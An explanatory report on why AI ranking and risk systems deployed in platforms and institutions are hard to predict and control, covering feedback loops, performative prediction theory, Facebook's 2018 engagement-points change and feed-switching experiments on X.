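# Predictability and controllability of large AI systems embedded in platforms and institutions

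## What it means to predict and control an AI system in use

Companies and public bodies use large AI systems to rank social media feeds, answer questions, direct police patrols, flag patients at risk and set rents. Each system affects people and organisations that react to it, and their reactions often become data for its next version. Researchers in machine learning, safety engineering and the social sciences all study how far anyone can foresee and steer the results.

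A social media feed's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, predicts which video a user will click and puts it at the top. Users click more on whatever is at the top, and the platform retrains the recommender on those clicks. Some of those clicks reflect the earlier ranking rather than the user's taste, but the platform cannot tell which from the click log alone. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the same effect for watch time, where a platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently and people therefore watch them for longer.

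A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the world and the changed world becomes its input. Loops differ in where the decision enters the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from lending. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves collects repayment records only for those applicants, and never learns whether the others would have repaid. A bank that charges risky applicants more interest makes them more likely to default, so the record then seems to confirm the model.

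### The system is larger than the software

A sociotechnical system is a technical system together with the people, organisations and rules that it works among. The term goes back to a British coal mine after the Second World War. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, describes how the owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker. A test of the machines alone would have shown an improvement, but discontent and slow work cancelled the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute observed and interviewed the miners, who had previously worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of their coal. The machines needed many workers at once, so nobody could see any longer what one team had achieved.

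*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) applies the idea to software that looks for welfare fraud. Two agencies could get quite different results from identical code, because whether people are treated fairly depends only partly on the model. It also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the software's advice, whether the agency prioritizes finding fraud or sparing the innocent, and whether citizens can appeal.

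Predictability is how well people can predict the effects of deploying or changing a system before they do it. Controllability is whether those responsible can get the effects they want from the system, in time and at an acceptable cost. A system can have either without the other. A platform's operators may fail to foresee a harmful effect but still undo it within hours by restoring the previous version. A tax office may know exactly which errors its software will make but lack the money or legal power to correct them.

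Engineers usually seek predictability by testing the parts of a system one at a time. Such tests miss emergent effects, which arise when parts interact and don't appear when any part is tested alone. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Every device worked as designed, disabling the rental cars on board when the ferries moved, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. According to Leveson and Thomas, separate tests suffice only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and take part in no feedback loops. A feed that retrains on its users' clicks meets none of these conditions.

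### Control as safety engineers describe it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that software often causes losses while doing exactly what its developers intended, and that older safety methods miss this because they look for a broken component. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. It uses the feedback to update its picture of the process, called a process model, and chooses its next action from that model. In a chemical plant, a reading of high pressure updates the model, and the controller acts to bring the pressure down.

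Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI and lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a means of changing the system's state, a way of observing that state, and a model of the process. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) had named nearly the same four conditions in work on safety management, so they are not specific to AI. For the feed, the controller is the team that runs the ranking. It can change the ranking weights and filters or go back to an earlier version. It observes the system through activity logs, surveys and complaints, and its model of the process is whatever it believes about why people click.

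Each of these can fail. The goal fails when a team optimises a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Platforms want satisfied users, but they can measure engagement, which is recorded activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) recalls a health care algorithm that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

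A team may also be unable to act effectively. For example, it can reorder posts, but it cannot make publishers write different ones. Even when it can act, it can do so wrongly. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish four ways this happens: the controller omits a necessary action, takes an unsafe one, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. Timing matters for AI in use because people may have changed their habits by the time the team makes a correction.

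Feedback can mislead a controller even when it arrives immediately. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could then shut off the engines. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas count this as another loss without a failed component, because the software responded correctly to a false indication that the lander had touched down. A feed team is in a similar position if it treats every click as evidence of what users like, since it will respond to a rise in clicks by promoting more of the same content.

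According to Dobbe, all four conditions failed together in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, nobody had modelled how a false accusation affects a household, and no safeguard limited the damage.

The engineering vocabulary fits best where people agree on the constraint, for example that a reactor must not burst. Fairness is harder to specify because, as Kudina and van de Poel point out, there are several measures of it and they conflict. A control loop can hold a system to a goal, but somebody has to choose the goal first, and in a welfare office that choice is political.

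### Predictions that change what they predict

The part of this problem that researchers have worked out mathematically is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts because people act on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that sound economic forecasting was impossible, since any authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the forecast and the outcome are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true after publication.

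Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Textbook theory supposes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model, so that deploying θ induces the data distribution D(θ). A difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift, and here the model itself causes the shift. The natural measure of a model is then its average loss on the data it induces, its performative risk:

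PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a score for how badly the model fits a data point z, and E is the average. Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning (fitting the present data better) and steering (moving people towards more predictable behaviour).

One might look for a stable point or for the best point. A stable point is a model that has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induces, so retraining changes nothing. The best point is the model with the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is judged on the data it would bring about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why the best point is much harder to certify. One can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether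 the same model comes back, but checking that a model is best requires knowing how people would have responded to every alternative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model.

To see how retraining behaves, suppose a platform predicts the average watch time of a certain kind of video, and the true average is 10 + εθ minutes, where θ is the prediction. People would watch for 10 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes. The platform starts from θ = 0 and sets θ each round to the average it just observed.

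| Feedback strength ε | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | approach 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | grow without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | approach 6.67 |

With ε = 0.5, each refit halves the distance to the stable point, 20. With ε = 1.2, the equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ still has a solution, θ = −50, but watch time cannot be negative, and each refit multiplies the distance from that solution by 1.2. In practice, something the formula leaves out, such as the number of hours in a day, would stop the growth. A negative ε describes a self-negating prediction, such as a forecast that a road will be quiet, which draws drivers to the road and fills it.

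Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence. Retraining approaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The term γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best-fitting parameters. The term β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this factor is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, which is why the threshold in the watch-time example is a feedback strength of 1.

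Retraining is guaranteed to converge when the condition holds, but can fail otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. Such cutoffs are common; schools, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold.

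In the watch-time example the stable point and the best point coincide, provided that promotion changes only the average and not the spread. They differ in another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the model's own score. The stable score is μ/(1 − ε) and the best score is μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the bias the coin would have without the model's influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the model at the stable point predicts heads with probability 75 percent in the favourable case, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. At the best point it predicts 83 percent and heads comes up only 77 percent of the time, yet the average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188). The exaggerated forecast makes the coin less random, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Best" here means the smallest prediction error, not the best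 result for the people concerned.

### What the theory can now say

Work from 2025 and 2026 has settled several questions that the original theorem left open. Morgenstern's doubt has a fairly complete answer where predictions affect outcomes but don't change people's recorded characteristics. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond. Predictions are calibrated when, for example, events with a forecast of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. But he also proved that such predictions can be as bad as possible in terms of error. Suppose a forecast of any probability makes the event happen with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then calibrated, including a constant 50 percent, which leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss even though a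 forecast of 100 percent would make it certain.

Strong feedback can make a stable point hard to compute. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above the threshold εβ/γ = 1, finding even an approximately stable point is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for either problem. The result holds even for squared error and linear responses, but it concerns the worst case with many parameters. With a single parameter, as in the watch-time example, the equation takes one line to solve.

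Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the operator draw at random from the models a learning procedure has produced over many rounds, instead of requiring a single model. If the procedure's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the mixture is approximately stable, with no assumption about how people respond. The cutoff case shows why this works. An operator who refits to all the data so far, not just the latest round, gets the sequence 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which approaches one half while the outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing among models at random seems harmless for ranking videos, but it would be much harder to defend to someone who had lost a benefit because of the draw.

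Hardt offers another remedy for strong feedback, a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero. In the watch-time example with ε = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 changes the update to (10 + 1.2θ)/1.5, and the predictions settle at 33.3. People then watch for 50 minutes on average, so the predictions remain a third too low. Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, such as the relative quality of videos, and this may be enough for ranking. But if promotion helps some videos more than others, even the order can be wrong.

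None of these theorems predicts what a particular platform will do. Perdomo and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated lender, starting from real credit records and assuming a rule for how applicants respond. The basic framework also assumes that the same model always induces the same data, whatever came before it. An operator rarely knows D(θ) or ε. The theory does identify the quantities that determine whether a loop settles, and it shows that a settled loop may still be a bad one.

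### Three sources of difficulty

In practice, AI systems are hard to predict and control because they learn, people adapt to them, and several systems react to one another. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

A system that learns from its own effects changes after its makers have tested it, so approving the first version in the watch-time example gives little assurance about the fourth. In principle, an operator can measure the feedback from successive rounds. Hardt shows that the ratio of two consecutive changes in the predictions gives its strength, which in the example is (22 − 10)/(10 − 0) = 1.2. But viewing habits also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If ε is 0.5 and the 10 minutes that people would watch anyway rise to 12 in the second round, the predictions are 10 and then 17, and the same calculation gives 0.7 instead of 0.5. An operator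 who cannot tell the two kinds of change apart may attribute outside changes to the model or the model's effects to outside causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats both kinds in one framework and studies when retraining can keep up with them.

People adapt to a system whether or not it learns. The best-known statement of this is Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, when a lender uses payment patterns to predict default, applicants change their patterns to get the loan, and the link between the patterns and default weakens. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law because it doesn't require anyone to game the system. Drivers who follow a route forecast into a traffic jam are only trying to get home. Professionals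 adapt too, as when doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is forecast to die, which makes the forecast come true. A proxy metric can also be wrong before anyone reacts to it, as health care costs were.

Several systems that react to one another can be unstable together even if each is stable by itself. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes banks that each train a model to predict defaults, while the models together affect who applies to which bank. Farina and Perdomo extend their stability result to such settings, but the result again does not show whether the stable outcome is a good one. Plain retraining can fail in these settings, as the watch-time formula shows. Suppose two platforms share an audience, so that the average watch time is 10 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, and both start with predictions of zero and retrain each round.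 If only one platform retrains while the other holds its prediction fixed, its predictions converge. If both retrain, each sees averages of 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, growing without limit, just as a single platform would with a feedback strength of 1.2. Neither company would find this problem by testing its own model, and neither could be sure of stopping it without knowing what the other was doing.

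## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed ranking

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open the site. Facebook had designed its recommender to show people relevant posts, but now wanted it to show posts that would lead to what the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between people. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, gave a large collection of internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator in 2021.

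### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for people than interacting with others. Fortune (2018) reported that he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had similarly argued that health and happiness depend heavily on relationships.

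The company also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Staff never established why the numbers had dropped, but they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

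These motives can be compatible, since people may well leave a site that is bad for them, but they conflict when a quarrel draws many comments and benefits nobody.

### How the points worked

The team had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. According to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what led them to post more. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out that the internal document mentions no survey about the content of the posts or comments.

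Under the weights for early 2018, a like earned one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, earned five. A reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment with at least five tokens (roughly, words) could count as significant, whether it was kind or abusive.

Suppose that one user posts a holiday photo and another posts a complaint about cyclists. The numbers of interactions here are invented:

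| Interaction | Points each | Holiday photo | Complaint about cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 300 likes = 300 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 15 "angry" = 75 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | none | 4 reshares = 20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 comments = 60 | 25 comments = 750 |
| Total | | 410 | 865 |

The photo gets 312 interactions and the complaint gets 64, but the complaint scores more than twice as many points. If only likes counted, the photo would have been far ahead.

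Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were. Interactions between members of the same group counted half, and those between strangers counted 0.3. If friends count in full and only strangers argue about the cyclists, the complaint falls to about 260 points and the photo ranks higher. If the people arguing belong to the same group, the complaint still narrowly ranks first, with about 433 points. The multiplier gave some protection against quarrels among strangers but did nothing to limit those among friends.

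The points measured success, and the ranking software had to predict which interactions would happen. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because earlier versions of the ranking had also used likes, comments and shares.

### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble reaching readers with its articles on animals and self-care. He wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

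Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. But that November, a Facebook researcher found some support for his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could produce both.

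In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative. The team attributed this to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

The 80 percent figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame Facebook. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found 43 percent more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017. The clashes, rather than Facebook's change, could explain much of that increase.

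Still, the accounts describe the same plausible mechanism, in which publishers and political parties write posts to provoke comments. Goodhart's law then applies to the comment count, and the pool of posts available to the feed also changes.

### What Facebook's tests could detect

Facebook tested the points before launch in three trials on a subset of users. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a changed version and compares them with the rest, which can show how users respond to existing posts. But publishers have little reason to change what they write for a small test group, so Facebook could learn little from such trials about what publishers would do once the change reached everyone.

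Some staff foresaw part of the problem. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), quotes an employee who warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that it was possible.

The change succeeded by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the posts were more trustworthy. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that reported an increase in time spent looking at the News Feed. These accounts may refer to different measures or periods.

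Survey results were less favourable. In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists repeatedly asked users about their feeds, and many felt that the quality had gone down.

The effects also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended video instead. The company adjusted its ranking within months when a growth measure fell, but took much longer to do so in response to complaints about divisive content.

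### The dispute over reshares

Facebook's integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, came to see reshares as a large part of the problem. Internal researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. The team focused on a term in the ranking called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

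A hypothetical example shows how much such a term could matter. Suppose a significant comment is worth 30 points and a user has a 1 percent chance of writing one on a post, which adds 0.3 expected points. She also has a 2 percent chance of resharing the post, and if she does, her friends will write ten significant comments. That adds 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points. Nearly all of the post's expected value then comes from comments her friends might write later, so she sees the post near the top of her feed even though she will probably ignore it.

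In spring 2020 Facebook cut the downstream term for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. The cut relied on software to recognise such posts, and in many countries at risk of violence the software missed a lot of them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan, therefore proposed a one-month test of removing the term for all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The test would also slow posts that were spreading quickly and demote posts that had passed through a chain of two or more reshares. None of these measures requires a person or software to judge what a post says.

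In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, gave Zuckerberg a proposal for a wider cut. According to her memo, he was open to testing the cut but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Some caution was reasonable, because the downstream term also helped harmless posts spread, and MSI was the company's main measure of whether the feed was working. But staff complained that MSI counted hostile arguments as meaningful interactions. If they were right, a successful fix would lower MSI by removing some of those arguments. The company would record that drop as a loss, so a test judged by MSI could not show whether MSI was a good measure.

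The integrity team's other tools did not always work. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which usually pushed the post far down the feed, since an average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion, enough to stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

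In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, said the company now felt the disadvantages of using engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits.

### The angry reaction

Facebook was also slow to change the weight of the "angry" emoji. Like the other reactions, it was worth five likes in 2017 and four from 2018. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing the weights of "angry" and some other reactions that year, but the company decided against treating one emotion differently from another. One employee had argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to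 protests against corrupt regimes.

In 2020 Facebook first cut the ranking weight of all emoji reactions to 1.5 times that of a like. That September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. A planning document from July indicates that the team had asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook set the signal's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were no less active. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off, which seems fair for this one signal. This result does not show that Facebook could have made the wider cut to the downstream term without reducing activity.

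The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that press coverage had left out the "love" reaction, which had the same extra weight as "angry" and was used about 25 times as often. The weekly counts were 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At the original weights, that comes to about 2 billion points for anger, 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes, so Facebook was not rewarding anger above everything else. But the data scientists were worried about where the angry reactions occurred, and a small total can still matter if most of it comes from the worst posts.

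The comment weight probably mattered more. In the invented example, setting the "angry" weight to zero lowers the complaint about cyclists from 865 points to 790, which is still nearly twice the photo's score.

### How strong is the evidence?

Facebook rejected the Journal's account. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He argued that researchers propose many ideas and that a company may reasonably reject some because of their downsides.

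Stone's answer is correct but mostly does not address the staff's narrower claim that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for divisive posts. Clegg's is harder to dismiss, because outsiders have seen only some of the documents, and people whose job is to look for harm wrote many of the critical ones. The memos are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what its managers decided, but much weaker evidence of how the change affected politics, because no one can observe how Polish politics would have developed without it.

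In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, the independent researchers Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) tried to measure the effect from outside the company. They collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed posts from 2012 to 2023 in a sample of them. They used the trend before 2018 to estimate what the political share of posts would have been without the change. The actual share was 15.5 percent higher than that estimate in the first year and 22.1 percent higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so a share of 18 percent, the average over the whole period, would rise to about 21 percent in the first year.

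The political share of posts rose because there were fewer posts about other things, while the number of political posts hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data cover what pages published, not what the feed displayed. It seems at least as likely that pages published less of the material that no longer reached anyone, which would fit Peretti's account. Zaman and colleagues also warn that elections, the pandemic and other changes to Facebook may have affected the figures.

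*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) examines how Americans engaged with links to 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020 and then fell again. The turning points roughly coincide with the 2018 change and another ranking update in 2020. Around both turning points, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened, and average news quality declined. The second turning point also coincides with the start of the pandemic, and the study could not separate the effects of the ranking changes from those of other causes.

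An experiment can separate them, though only in an artificial setting. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues gave 1,534 people in the United States ranked lists of ten news articles. The articles in each list covered the same event but came from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it, and their choices changed the ranking for later participants.

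In the neutral version, each click added one point to an article's popularity and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points, and people on the left, centre and right each saw a ranking based only on their own group's choices. People on the left and right then clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often than in the neutral version, and on centrist articles 15 to 20 percent less often.

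In an earlier round with 432 people, those with the most extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else. A ranking that rewards likes and shares therefore gives extreme users more influence over what moderate users on their side see. Top positions also attract extra clicks, which strengthens the effect.

This is the best evidence of the three that engagement ranking can cause such a shift, but it is weak evidence of how large the shift was on Facebook. The experiment used an extreme reward, and it changed the reward and personalisation together. In simulations, each had an effect on its own, and personalisation did more to drive the two sides apart. D'Ignazi and colleagues also measured only what people clicked on, not whether anyone's opinions changed.

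### What users say they want

If engagement is a poor proxy, a platform could ask people which posts they want to see and rank by their answers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) tested this on Twitter and found that ranking by stated preferences could make emotionally charged, divisive posts less prominent, but possibly make posts that agreed with the user's existing views more prominent. A modified version avoided this increase and greatly reduced hostility towards the other side. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found, by contrast, that ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to posts from people's own racial or religious group. The Twitter study had only about 20 tweets per user to rearrange, so it is uncertain how the method would perform on a full feed.

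For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to put together a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and rated the result as more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The researchers excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, though this ruled out only four of the 38 who passed the other checks. The sample is too small to show how common the gap is.

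Users can't rate every post, so a platform that asks for ratings has to predict most of the answers, and the predictions may be wrong in new ways. Facebook had also asked users before the 2018 change, and many of them placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the person resharing and that person's friends. The formula still gave a plain reshare five times the weight of a like.

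Switching the ranking off would be simpler, but *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that a Facebook employee wrote in 2018 that usage drops immediately wherever the company does so. Academics working with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, tested a chronological feed during the 2020 US election.

Meta has since moved further from the 2018 design. Its feed increasingly includes recommended posts from sources that users don't follow, and changes to the algorithm made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga and colleagues, 2025). The weight of the angry reaction was still zero in October 2021. Nearly all the weights given here come from Haugen's documents, not from Facebook's own publications. The documents end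 in 2021, so they don't show how much a comment counts today.

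## Experiments that switch or re-rank the feed on X and other platforms

Experiments on live feeds assign people to different feeds at random, so they can isolate the effects of ranking, which studies of Facebook's 2018 change could not do. Researchers either switch people between the platform's ranking and a chronological feed or rearrange the platform's output before users see it. Most effects have been small or undetectable. But in one experiment on X, formerly Twitter, turning the ranking on changed some political views, and turning it off did not change them back.

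### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X users could choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" used a recommender that reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used the tabs to run an experiment without the company's involvement. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer, and surveyed them before and after. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed both surveys.

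Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed.

| Outcome | Level among people who stayed on the chronological feed | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
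| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

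All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. Gauthier and colleagues combined the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel about their own party and about the other one.

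The switching-on result comes from 1,206 people, in groups of 626 and 580. With groups that size, a difference of 5.5 percentage points reflects the answers of about 33 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined index is 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate. Most of the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample is too small to be sure. The switching-off comparison has 3,759 people, enough to detect a reversal as large as the original shift.

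Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each tab. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic feed. From the chronological to the algorithmic feed, the share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent and the share of liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. People therefore moved to the right after a modest change in the political mix of their feeds.

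### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm shows people new accounts, which they follow and keep following. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative activists gained followers this way, but liberal accounts and news outlets did not.

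The researchers then examined what the "Following" tab would show these people. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 60 percent, for those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

A feed algorithm can change what a user sees even after she switches it off, because she may keep following accounts it showed her. In a hypothetical example, she follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, so her chronological feed has 100 posts a day. She then follows five activists the algorithm has shown her, who each post 20 times a day. When she switches the algorithm off, she still follows them, so her chronological feed has 200 posts a day, and half come from people she might never have found without the algorithm.

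The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't cover cases like this, in which the same chronological rule produces different feeds depending on whether someone has ever used the algorithm. A platform therefore can't count on undoing a harmful effect by restoring an earlier version of its software. It would also have to remove accounts from the lists of accounts people follow, and users who had chosen those accounts could reasonably object.

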